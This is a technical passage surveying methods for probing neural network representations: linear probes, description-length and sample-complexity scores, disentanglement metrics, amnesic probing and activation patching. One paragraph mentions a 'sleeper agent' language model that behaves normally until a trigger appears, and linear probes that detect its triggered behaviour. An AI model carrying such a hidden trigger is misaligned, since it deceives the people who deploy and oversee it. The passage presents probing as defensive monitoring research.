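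### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of this work is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their inputs as directions in the space of hidden vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. It distinguishes a strong version, that networks represent all features this way, from a weak version, that they represent some this way. The onion codes contradict the strong version. The survey also treats the weekday circles as evidence against it, although Engels and colleagues consider them linear in the broader sense.

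Defenders can reply that apparent failures often disappear with a better choice of label or subspace. Othello is their best example. Another is the set of spatial relations that Tehenan and colleagues studied in a Llama model. Linear probes predicted the relations as well as nonlinear probes did, but in the full hidden vector at layer 24, the directions for "above" and "below" were 63 degrees from being exact opposites, and those for "in front" and "behind" were 84 degrees off. Projecting onto a few principal components reduced these deviations to 12 and 6 degrees. Some improvement is expected because the projection discards whatever else the vectors contain, but the result still suggests that the relations had a tidy linear structure.

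This reply is reasonable when the goal is to find out which variables a network uses, but it helps less when the goal is to measure whether a code contains a particular label. A researcher who wants to know how much an autoencoder's code reveals about the digit can't replace the digit with another label that happens to be linearly separable. Finding a better label may also require the understanding that the probe was supposed to provide.

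There is also a danger that the hypothesis becomes impossible to refute. The survey points out that the weak version survives any counterexample, because one can always answer that the feature in question wasn't among the "some". It therefore proposes to test one claim at a time. One first fixes a model, a location in it such as a layer, a feature y and a distribution 𝒟 of inputs, and also chooses a loss ℓ and a tolerance ε. If h(x) is the vector at that location, the feature is linearly represented there when

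$$\text{there exist } W, b \text{ such that}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ell\left(W h(x)+b,\; y(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

Every item on the list can change the answer. Whether Othello-GPT represents the board linearly depends on the feature and on whether 𝒟 includes positions from both players' turns. In an older example from the survey, the result depended on the data. Simple vector arithmetic on GloVe word vectors, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear map from countries to their capitals but not from companies to their chief executives. They attribute the difference to how often the pairs occur together in the training text.

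The loss and the tolerance matter just as much. If the loss is classification error and the tolerance is 25%, the ring example counts as linearly represented, at least in the limit of a very tight central cluster. Under cross-entropy, no linear probe does better on this example than one that ignores the code. In the five-cluster example, the result depends on the exact feature, because a linear probe can predict "which cluster" without errors but fails to predict "central or not".

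The survey's appendix describes linear separability using a single plane, which is stricter than the definition above for a label with more than two classes. A paper that reports a class as linearly separable should therefore state whether its probe compared all the classes or tested one class against the rest.

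## Scores that count the effort of extracting a label

A linear probe and an MLP probe each test a code at one level of effort. When the MLP probe does better, as it did on most of Seybold and colleagues' codes, the two scores don't show how much more data or capacity it needed. Several measures therefore track a probe's loss as it receives more labelled examples or more parameters, and summarize the resulting curve as one number. When a label is easy to extract, the probe reaches a low loss with few examples or parameters.

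### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov treat probing as a communication problem. Alice and Bob both have the codes of n inputs, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe c, she could send the label y of code z in −log₂ c(y|z) bits, which is the probe's loss on that example. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice must convey that too. The description length is the total number of bits for the labels and the probe. A probe that memorises random labels can make few errors, but it takes many bits to convey.

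Voita and Titov calculate this total in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights θ explicitly. She and Bob share a prior distribution α over the weights, and training produces a second distribution β:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i|z_i)\right]$$

This has the same form as a VAE's rate plus distortion, with the probe's weights in place of the latent code. Alice needs few bits to send a weight that can vary without harming the predictions, because she can send it imprecisely.

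In the online code, Alice sends no weights at all. She and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, training procedure and random seed, and divide the labels into blocks that end at positions t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. Alice sends the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both then train the same probe on that block and get identical weights, so Alice can use the probe to send the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block. The total is

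$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i=t_j+1}^{t_{j+1}}\log_2 c_j(y_i|z_i)$$

where c_j is the probe trained on the first t_j examples.

For example, suppose there are 700 labels from four equally frequent classes, in blocks of 100, 200 and 400, and we want to compare two codes, A and B:

| Block | Labels | Loss per label, code A | Bits, code A | Loss per label, code B | Bits, code B |
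|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.5 | 300 |
| 3 | 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.2 | 80 |
| Total | 700 | | 380 | | 580 |

By the third block, the probes do equally well on both codes, so an ordinary test at that point would show no difference. The 200 extra bits for code B come from the second block, when the probe had only 100 training examples. Sending all 700 labels without a probe would take 1,400 bits.

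The online total also gives an estimate of how many bits are needed to describe the probe. If a probe trained on all 700 labels has a loss of 0.2 bits per label, the labels account for 140 bits of the total. Voita and Titov attribute the remaining 240 bits (code A) or 440 bits (code B) to the probe.

### Real and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tags and their control task, which gives each word one random tag. The training set had 950,028 labels, which would take about 5.2 million bits to send without a probe. The probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

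| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 1, the accuracies differed by less than six percentage points, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits. The variational code gave similar figures, 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random tags. Its training method also removes unneeded hidden units from the probe. At layer 1, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for the random tags kept 272 and 260.

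At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags than on the real ones, though the random tags' codelength was much longer. Voita and Titov conclude that codelength is correct here and accuracy is not, but the accuracy is what one would expect. Layer 0 represents each word without its context, and a word alone determines its random tag but not always its real one. The random tags take more bits because no rule connects them, so Alice has to convey the tag of each new word separately. With a vocabulary of 40,000 words and 4 bits per tag, that would take 160 kilobits on average, however good the code or the probe. Accuracy measures how well the probe does after training, while description length also includes the effort needed to reach that performance.

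Codelength depended less on the probe's design than accuracy did. Voita and Titov tried ten MLP designs, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, eight of the ten were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags always had the longer codelength. The difference in codelength varied in size. At layer 1, the online codelength was 87 to 96 kilobits for the real tags and 477 to 790 for the random ones.

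Description length also distinguished a trained ELMo from one with random weights above layer 0. In a second set of part-of-speech experiments, accuracy at layer 1 was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, and the online codelengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. The pattern didn't hold for coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the random layers needed 65 kilobits and layer 0 alone needed 60.

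### Description length in practice

The online code needs only an ordinary probe, trained several times. Voita and Titov split the data into blocks ending at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100%, which required ten rounds of training. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) used nine blocks, the first with 64 examples, and held out a tenth of the available data at each stage to choose the probe's settings. It averaged the result over five random seeds because the result depends on the order of the examples and the initial weights.

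Researchers still use the method. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) measures how well models represent the phonological features of speech sounds in several languages. The languages have different numbers of sounds, so the paper divides the codelength without a probe by the online codelength to get a compression score that is comparable across datasets. *PolyPythias* (2025) trains probes on a description-length objective to compare fifty training runs of language models, and finds that representations of linguistic properties stay similar across random seeds.

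*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to a model of time series. To save computation, it updates one probe continually on a mixture of new and old examples instead of retraining it for each block. Under its criterion, a selective probe should compress the real labels but not those of a control task. This is hard to achieve on control tasks like Hewitt and Liang's, in which random labels repeat. The probe on ELMo's first layer compressed the random tags about tenfold, because after learning a word's tag it could reuse that tag whenever the word recurred.

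Description length also has limits. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) notes that it requires categorical labels, so it couldn't be applied directly to a probe that predicts distances in a parse tree. The paper also finds that some of the language models it probed had indistinguishable codelengths even though their cross-entropies ranged from 1.9 to 2.5.

### Loss against data

Description length also depends on the number of labels. Each new label adds at least H(Y|Z) bits on average, so if the code leaves any uncertainty about the label, as codes sampled from a VAE usually do, the total grows without limit, even after the probe has stopped improving. On the dueling model's codes for Stochastic MNIST, the MLP probe had a cross-entropy of 0.31 nats, so at that loss every further 10,000 labels would add 3,100 nats.

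*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) compares measures by plotting L(n), a probe's expected loss on new data after training on n examples. An ordinary held-out score is one point on this curve, and description length is the area under the curve up to n. With unlimited data, the loss of a sufficiently expressive probe approaches H(Y|Z), which gives the mutual information.

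A parity task shows that the better of two codes can depend on n, the number of labelled examples. Each input is a string of random bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in some unknown subset are 1. One code is the label with occasional errors, and the other is the raw string. A learner can use the noisy label immediately but can never correct its errors. With the raw string, each labelled example gives one linear equation about the unknown subset, and the learner can predict every label perfectly once it has as many independent equations as there are bits.

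With 100 bits and a 10% error rate, for example, the noisy label leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per example. With the raw string, nearly every label is unpredictable until the learner has seen about 100 examples, and after that the learner can predict every label. Held-out loss is therefore lower for the noisy label up to about 100 examples and lower for the raw string from then on. Description length is lower for the noisy label up to about 213 examples, because the raw string's total still includes the 100 bits needed to encode the early labels.

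The switch also requires a learner that can solve equations of this kind. Gradient descent is bad at learning parities over many bits, so an ordinary MLP probe might never do better on the raw string, however many examples it was trained on.

### Setting a target loss

Whitney and colleagues remove the dependence on n by asking how much it costs to reach a chosen loss ε. Surplus description length adds up the loss above ε over an unlimited supply of examples, and ε sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach ε:

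$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\max\left(0,\,L(n)-\varepsilon\right), \qquad \varepsilon\mathrm{SC} = \min\{n : L(n)\le\varepsilon\}$$

In the parity example with ε = 0.1 bits, the raw string has a surplus description length of about 90 bits and a sample complexity of just over 100. Both measures are infinite for the noisy label because it never reaches the target. With ε = 0.5 bits, the noisy label meets the target almost immediately, while the raw string still needs about 100 examples. The ranking no longer depends on the size of the dataset, but it does depend on ε.

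For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues recommend training a large model on the raw inputs and using its validation loss as ε. For applications, they suggest setting ε from the design requirements. Sample complexity can also be defined by accuracy rather than loss, for instance as the number of labels needed to reach 95% accuracy.

They tested the measures on MNIST with three representations of each image: the last hidden layer of a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the raw pixels, and the eight-dimensional mean code of a VAE. The probe had two hidden layers of 512 units, ε was 0.1, and losses and description lengths are in nats:

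| Measure | Labelled images | CIFAR-10 network | Pixels | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | 60 | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Description length | 60 | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| Held-out loss | 31,936 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Description length | 31,936 | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Surplus description length | 31,936 | 261 | 1,837 | over 1,705 |
| ε sample complexity | 31,936 | 3,395 | 31,936 | over 31,936 |

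The VAE's codes are best by both measures with 60 labels, but they have the highest loss with 31,936. They can't contain more information about the digit than the pixels do, by the data processing inequality, so their advantage with few labels must come from being easier to learn from. Their description length is still slightly shorter than that of the pixels at 31,936 labels, because the total includes this early advantage.

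None of the representations reached the target loss with 60 labels, so the surplus measures gave only lower bounds instead of a ranking. The pixel probe did especially badly, taking 147 nats to send the 60 digits when sending them without a probe takes 138. Its predictions were therefore worse on average than giving each digit a probability of 10%.

The ranking of ELMo's layers also changed with the number of labelled words. With 461, layer 0 had the shortest description length, but with 474,838 it had by far the longest. Layer 1 reached a loss of 0.1 with about 238,000 labels, layer 2 needed all 474,838, and layer 0 did not reach that loss even with all of them.

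### Using the final loss as the baseline

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, object that surplus description length requires a practically unlimited supply of data and, in its basic form, the best achievable loss, which is usually unknown. Their alternative subtracts the loss that the trained model actually reaches on test data:

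$$\mathrm{EDL} = L_{\text{online}} - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

In the three-block example, if the final test loss is 0.2 bits, the excess description length is 240 bits for code A and 440 bits for code B. Voita and Titov's estimates of the probe's share of the description length are the same, although they use the final probe's loss on the transmitted labels instead of on test data.

Donoway and colleagues developed excess description length to study how much a language model learns from fine-tuning, where a high value means that training added a lot of information. For a probe on a frozen code, a low value can mean either that the label was easy to learn or that the probe learned nothing. If labels are drawn at random for every example, the value is close to zero because the final loss is as high as the initial one. Researchers therefore have to report the final loss alongside it.

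The excess also depends on the training algorithm, as Donoway and colleagues acknowledge. A higher learning rate might lower the final loss but make the early predictions worse. Whitney and colleagues say that their measures also depend on the algorithm, and suggest combining several algorithms. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) does this for description length by switching between probes as the dataset grows. It might use a linear probe to encode the early blocks and an MLP to encode the later ones, so the user doesn't have to choose between them in advance.

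### Loss against capacity

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *DCI-ES*, keep the amount of data fixed and vary the capacity of the probe. They train probes with capacities κ₁ < κ₂ < … < κ_T and record the held-out loss ℓ_t of each. Let ℓ_min be the lowest of these losses, which occurs at step t\*. The area between the curve and that lowest loss is

$$A = \sum_{t=2}^{t^*}\left(\frac{\ell_{t-1}+\ell_t}{2}-\ell_{\min}\right)(\kappa_t-\kappa_{t-1})$$

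and the explicitness of the code is

$$E = 1 - \frac{A}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\kappa_T-\kappa_1)(\ell_{\text{base}}-\ell_{\text{best}})}$$

where ℓ_base is the loss of a predictor that ignores the code and ℓ_best is the best loss possible, often zero. Explicitness is 1 if the weakest probe already reaches the code's lowest loss. It is 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from ℓ_base to ℓ_best as capacity grows.

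Suppose three probes with capacities 0, 1 and 2 have losses of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, with ℓ_base = 1 and ℓ_best = 0. The area is 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 and the denominator is 1, so explicitness is 0.65.

Eastwood and colleagues measured the explicitness of autoencoder codes on MPI3D-Real, a set of about a million photographs of a robot arm. Seven known factors vary between the photographs, including the colour of the object it holds and the angles of the arm. The capacity of an MLP probe was the logarithm of the number of parameters it had beyond those of a linear probe, plus one. They also report informativeness, which is 1 minus the loss of the best probe. Both scores are averages over the seven factors:

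| Dimensions of the code | Informativeness | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Informativeness hardly changes beyond ten dimensions, but explicitness rises from 0.72 to 0.93 because linear probes do much better on the wider codes. Some of that rise comes from the width itself, as Cover's theorem would suggest.

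The five-dimensional code is slightly more explicit than the seven-dimensional one, although it contains much less information. This is possible because the formula compares each code with its own lowest loss, so high explicitness is desirable only if informativeness is also high. If a code is pure noise, no probe can do better than the weakest one, so the area is zero and explicitness is a perfect 1.

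The result also depends on the family of probes. With MLP probes, explicitness was 0.82 for the raw photographs and 0.71 for a VAE with ten-dimensional codes. With a linear classifier on random Fourier features (sines and cosines of random weighted sums of the inputs), the order was reversed, with 0.44 for the photographs and 0.69 for the VAE. Measuring capacity on a linear scale instead of a logarithmic one left the ranking essentially the same, except for the raw photographs with MLP probes.

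### Disentanglement and linear mixing

Explicitness extends an older set of scores for disentanglement. To calculate disentanglement, one trains probes to predict each factor and estimates how important every coordinate is to each prediction. If P_ij is the share of coordinate i's importance that goes to factor j, and there are K factors, the coordinate's score is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

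A coordinate's disentanglement score is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The score for the whole code is an average over coordinates, weighted by importance. A related score, completeness, is 1 if each factor can be predicted from a single coordinate.

A code can have a disentanglement of zero and still be perfect for a linear probe. Suppose there are two factors, y₁ and y₂, and the code consists of their sum and difference:

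$$z_1 = y_1+y_2,\quad z_2 = y_1-y_2 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad y_1=\tfrac{1}{2}(z_1+z_2),\quad y_2=\tfrac{1}{2}(z_1-z_2)$$

A linear probe recovers both factors exactly, but it gives the two coordinates equally large weights for each factor. Every share is ½, so both coordinates score 1 + 2 × ½ × log₂ ½ = 0.

Eastwood and colleagues built a code of this type, which they call linearly mixed labels, by making each coordinate a nearly equal mixture of all the factors. In theory, it scores 0 for disentanglement and completeness and 1 for informativeness and explicitness. With MLP probes on MPI3D-Real, they measured 0.13 for disentanglement, 0.22 for completeness, and 1.0 for both informativeness and explicitness.

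With random forests, the same code's explicitness fell to 0.72. A random forest combines decision trees that split on one coordinate at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate a weighted sum. Disentanglement therefore matters more for using trees or inspecting coordinates one by one than for using a linear probe.

Trained models show the same distinction. On MPI3D-Real, a β-VAE scored 0.46 for disentanglement and an ordinary VAE scored 0.15, but their explicitness was almost equal, at 0.74 and 0.71. Across 30 autoencoders, explicitness measured with MLP probes correlated at 0.96 with the performance of linear probes on 14 further tasks, while disentanglement correlated at only 0.15. The high correlation isn't surprising, because Eastwood and colleagues built the tasks from the same seven factors, as weighted sums and thresholds, and explicitness depends heavily on how well a linear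 probe predicts those factors.

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that disentanglement scores also depend on the size of the code. They constructed codes that mix five factors linearly and increased the number of coordinates. The score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many coordinates as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many, although the codes were still entangled. A code can therefore appear better disentangled than another just because it is wider.

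*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies these scores to sparse autoencoders trained on activations of two small language models. The test used generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were all high for the sparse codes, but not for the original activations. Completeness was low because the sparse autoencoders spread a concept over several latents. A probe's performance generally stopped improving at about ten latents.

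### Choosing between the scores

These scores answer different practical questions, and each of them leaves some choices to the user:

| Score | Held fixed | Left to the user | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | The labelled dataset | Probe design, training procedure, and block sizes or a prior | About ten rounds of training for an online code, repeated for several orderings |
| Surplus description length and ε sample complexity | The target loss | The target, probe design and training procedure | Repeated training at 10 to 20 dataset sizes, and enough labels to reach the target |
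| Explicitness | The labelled dataset and the probe family | How to measure capacity, its range, and the baseline losses | A separate probe for each capacity and each factor |

Sample complexity is useful when labels have to be paid for, because it estimates how many to buy. Description length suits comparisons of codes or layers on a fixed dataset, and explicitness suits cases where the readout has to be small. These scores usually take little computation, because only the probes need training. For their MNIST curves, Whitney and colleagues trained 160 probes per representation, with eight random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes, in minutes on one GPU. The part-of-speech experiment took about an hour.

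All of these scores still depend on the choice of probe. In the earlier example of a class inside a ring, the best linear probe assigns each class a probability of 0.5 however many examples it sees. An online code with linear probes would therefore always need at least 1 bit per label, while one with quadratic probes would soon need almost none. A capacity curve would show the difference if it included nonlinear probes.

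A single score can also hide the fact that two curves cross, as the curves for the VAE's codes and the raw pixels did on MNIST. Publishing the curve avoids this problem and requires no extra experiments, because the researchers have already trained the probes.

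## What a successful probe says about use and understanding

Researchers call a code interpretable if a probe can predict a label from it, if the network uses the information about that label, or if a person can understand the code. These are separate claims, and a probe's accuracy supports only the first.

Suppose a code has two coordinates, a and b, and the rest of the network outputs "yes" if a is positive and "no" otherwise. The label is the sign of b. A linear probe predicts the label perfectly, but changing b never changes the output, so the network doesn't use the coordinate that encodes the label. If a and b have the same sign for 90% of inputs, the output still matches the label 90% of the time. To find out which coordinate affects the output, one has to change the code and observe the result.

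Some applications need only decodability. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes for a "sleeper agent", a language model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. The probes, built without examples of the trigger, detected triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. Such a monitor needs a reliable signal, whether or not the model uses the direction that the probe reads.

### Properties the task doesn't need

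In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode only what their task requires. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a dataset of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they trained networks on the roughly 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They then froze the networks and trained an MLP probe to distinguish past from present tense in other sentences.

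For one recurrent network, the probe identified tense with 82.9% accuracy after training on mixed tenses and 82.8% after training on the past tense alone, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were similar for whether the subject was singular or plural (79.5% and 78.8%) and for the object (76.1% and 75.5%).

Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the word vectors started from random values instead, accuracy on tense fell to 63.8% and 63.1%, but the two kinds of training data still gave nearly the same result. Some present-tense sentences probably remained after selection, because the automatic rules for tense agreed with the labels in the probing dataset only 89% of the time.

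An artificial task avoids this problem. A network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it from the network's vectors with accuracy well above chance. When the researchers made the vectors smaller, the network did the task equally well but the probe's accuracy fell. A narrow code may therefore contain less irrelevant information, and in a VAE any unused information also adds to the rate. The hidden vectors of a large language model are much less constrained in these ways.

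### Removing information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing the information that a probe had found. They worked with the vectors from which BERT predicts words:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the vectors.
2. Remove from every vector h its component along the probe's weight vector w (a probe with several classes has one weight vector for each, and the procedure removes them all):

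$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always naming the most common class.
4. Pass the changed vectors to BERT's output layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

Removing directions may do damage whatever information they contain, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions:

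| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
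| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Word accuracy is so high because BERT's input included the word it had to predict. Removing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than five, which is good evidence that BERT uses part of speech. Phrase boundaries were also easy to decode, but removing them did not lower accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them at this point.

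"Amnesic Probing" also concludes that dependency labels are important for word prediction, but the evidence for this is weaker. Erasing the labels meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, which left only 30, and removing 738 random dimensions was nearly as harmful.

Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero, but six properties are too few to rule out a fairly strong correlation.

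The results also depend on whether BERT's input includes the word to be predicted. In a second experiment, that word was hidden, as in BERT's training, and BERT predicted about 57% of words correctly before any information was removed. Removing information about phrase boundaries in this setting lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 points for phrase ends, slightly more than removing random directions did.

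If a network performs just as well after a property is removed from its representations, that doesn't prove that it doesn't use the property. Barez and colleagues point out that the network may hold a second copy of the information or compute the same output another way. The procedure also removes only what linear probes can find, so a later nonlinear layer might still recover the property.

### When removal takes too much

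Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that the procedure can also make an unused property look important. Their argument applies to the network that answers "yes" when a is positive. Suppose the probe's training data contain four codes, written as (a, b):

$$(1,1),\quad (-1,-1),\quad (-1,3),\quad (1,-3)$$

The sign of b always gives the label, so a probe that uses only b makes no errors, and the nearest codes lie at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that uses a + b also makes no errors, but its nearest codes lie √2 from the boundary. A training method that maximizes the margin therefore produces the probe that uses a + b. Kumar and colleagues note that ordinary logistic training approaches the same solution if it runs long enough.

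Removing the direction of a + b replaces a with (a − b)/2. This is zero for the first two codes, so the network can no longer answer for them. Its answers also now depend on b, which it didn't use before. A researcher who saw only the fall in accuracy would wrongly conclude that the network had been using the label.

To test this on real text, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers only on examples with one value of a given concept, so that the classifiers didn't use it. One classifier decided whether a sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of a negation word such as "never", which is common in contradictions. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probe's data, repeatedly removing the negation concept reduced the classifier to guessing.

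Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial dataset where the task and concept labels agreed 80% of the time, changing the concept in the input shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points when its accuracy began to drop. This shift was larger than before any removal.

Removing random directions is not a sufficient control, because a random direction in a large space will rarely line up with the feature the task depends on. Elazar and colleagues used another control that is more likely to reveal whether the procedure removed other information. They gave the correct label back to the network as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If losing the property alone caused the damage, performance should recover. It did for most properties, but for dependency labels it reached only 73.8%, and they acknowledge that the procedure must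 have removed other information. Kumar and colleagues recommend first trying any removal method on a classifier known not to use the concept.

### Swapping activations and unrestricted maps

Researchers can also transfer information from one input to another instead of removing it. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs with different labels and replaces the part of the second hidden vector that lies in the probe's subspace with the corresponding part of the first. If the output for the second input shifts towards the first label, the network uses something in that subspace. The edits to Othello-GPT's board representation were similar, but they added probe directions instead of copying activations from another game.

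A more ambitious version tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Let v be an intermediate variable in the algorithm. One trains an invertible map φ that turns a hidden vector into new coordinates, some of which are meant to represent v. One then takes those coordinates from input 2 and the rest from input 1, and maps the result back:

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi_v(h_2),\ \varphi_{\text{rest}}(h_1)\big)$$

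The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

Researchers usually restrict φ to linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the test is almost uninformative without such a restriction, because if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm that solves a task and any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs have different hidden vectors and that every layer can lead to every output. In effect, φ can recognise each input from its vector and arrange the space so that every swap produces the desired output. Unlimited probes have a similar problem, since they can recover any label from a code that gives every input a different vector.

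Sutter and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Pythia language models. Each text introduced two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stopped just before naming the person Kristi gave something to, so the correct continuation was "Juana". The two larger models learned the task, while those with 31 and 70 million parameters didn't. With a nonlinear φ, however, interchange intervention accuracy was close to 100% even for models with random weights. With a linear φ, it came close to 100% only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and during that model's training it roughly followed the model's ability to do the task.

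The choice of map also affected which layers appeared to contain a variable. In a small network that compared pairs of vectors, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the network no longer represented the variables in a simple form there. Nonlinear maps scored nearly perfectly in all three layers.

These results favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. A linear φ sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may also have learned part of the task. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe the features are linear. Otherwise, one has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, as with probes.

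Another check is to test the map on new texts. The nonlinear map failed when the test texts contained names that weren't in the training texts. The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists for a given set of inputs, and there is no reason to expect a map that works by lookup to work on other inputs.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead by linking causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps make this more likely, and in one case the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Such a result doesn't prove that the real variable is absent, since the network may represent it nonlinearly.

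### Information that reaches the output scores

Whether a network uses information also depends on what one counts as its output. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed vision-language models pictures of simple geometric objects and asked whether a certain object was present. The models had to answer in one word. To choose this word, a model gives a score, or logit, to every word in its vocabulary. The researchers trained linear probes to predict properties of the picture from the hidden vectors and from the highest of these scores. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

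| What the probe receives | Material of the object | Size of the object | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector, best layer | 84% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Scores for "Yes" and "No" | 50% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Roughly 70 scores | 71% | 81% | 1.27 |
| Roughly 500 scores | 82% | 87% | 0.84 |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |

The scores for "Yes" and "No" contain almost no information about the material, so the material hardly affects the answer. But it does affect the scores of other words, even when the question doesn't mention it. Whether the model uses the material therefore depends on whether we define its output as the answer or as the full list of scores. The same issue arises with an autoencoder, where changing a latent coordinate may alter many pixels of a reconstructed 7 without turning it into another digit.

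Fedzechkina and colleagues are mainly concerned about privacy. Some companies let users see the 20 highest scores, and from those alone, probes still predicted the material with 61% accuracy and the size with up to 67%.

### Probes that predict the effect of patching

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, combined probes with patching by using the effect of an intervention as the probe's label. They had two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, write out their reasoning on questions from 25 tasks. They then inserted the hidden vector of each word or word fragment in the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise.

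Linear probes predicted this label for new questions with an average AUC of 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. Vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so the probes might have been detecting only position. To check, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among vectors at the same position and trained the same kind of probe on them. The AUC fell to 0.55 for LLaMA and 0.53 for Qwen, so position explains little of the result.

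They then built a direction for each question by subtracting half the average of its failed vectors from the average of its recovering ones. Turning the model's last hidden vector towards this direction before it answered raised accuracy from 46% to 85% for LLaMA and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. With written reasoning, the models reached only 69% and 77%, respectively.

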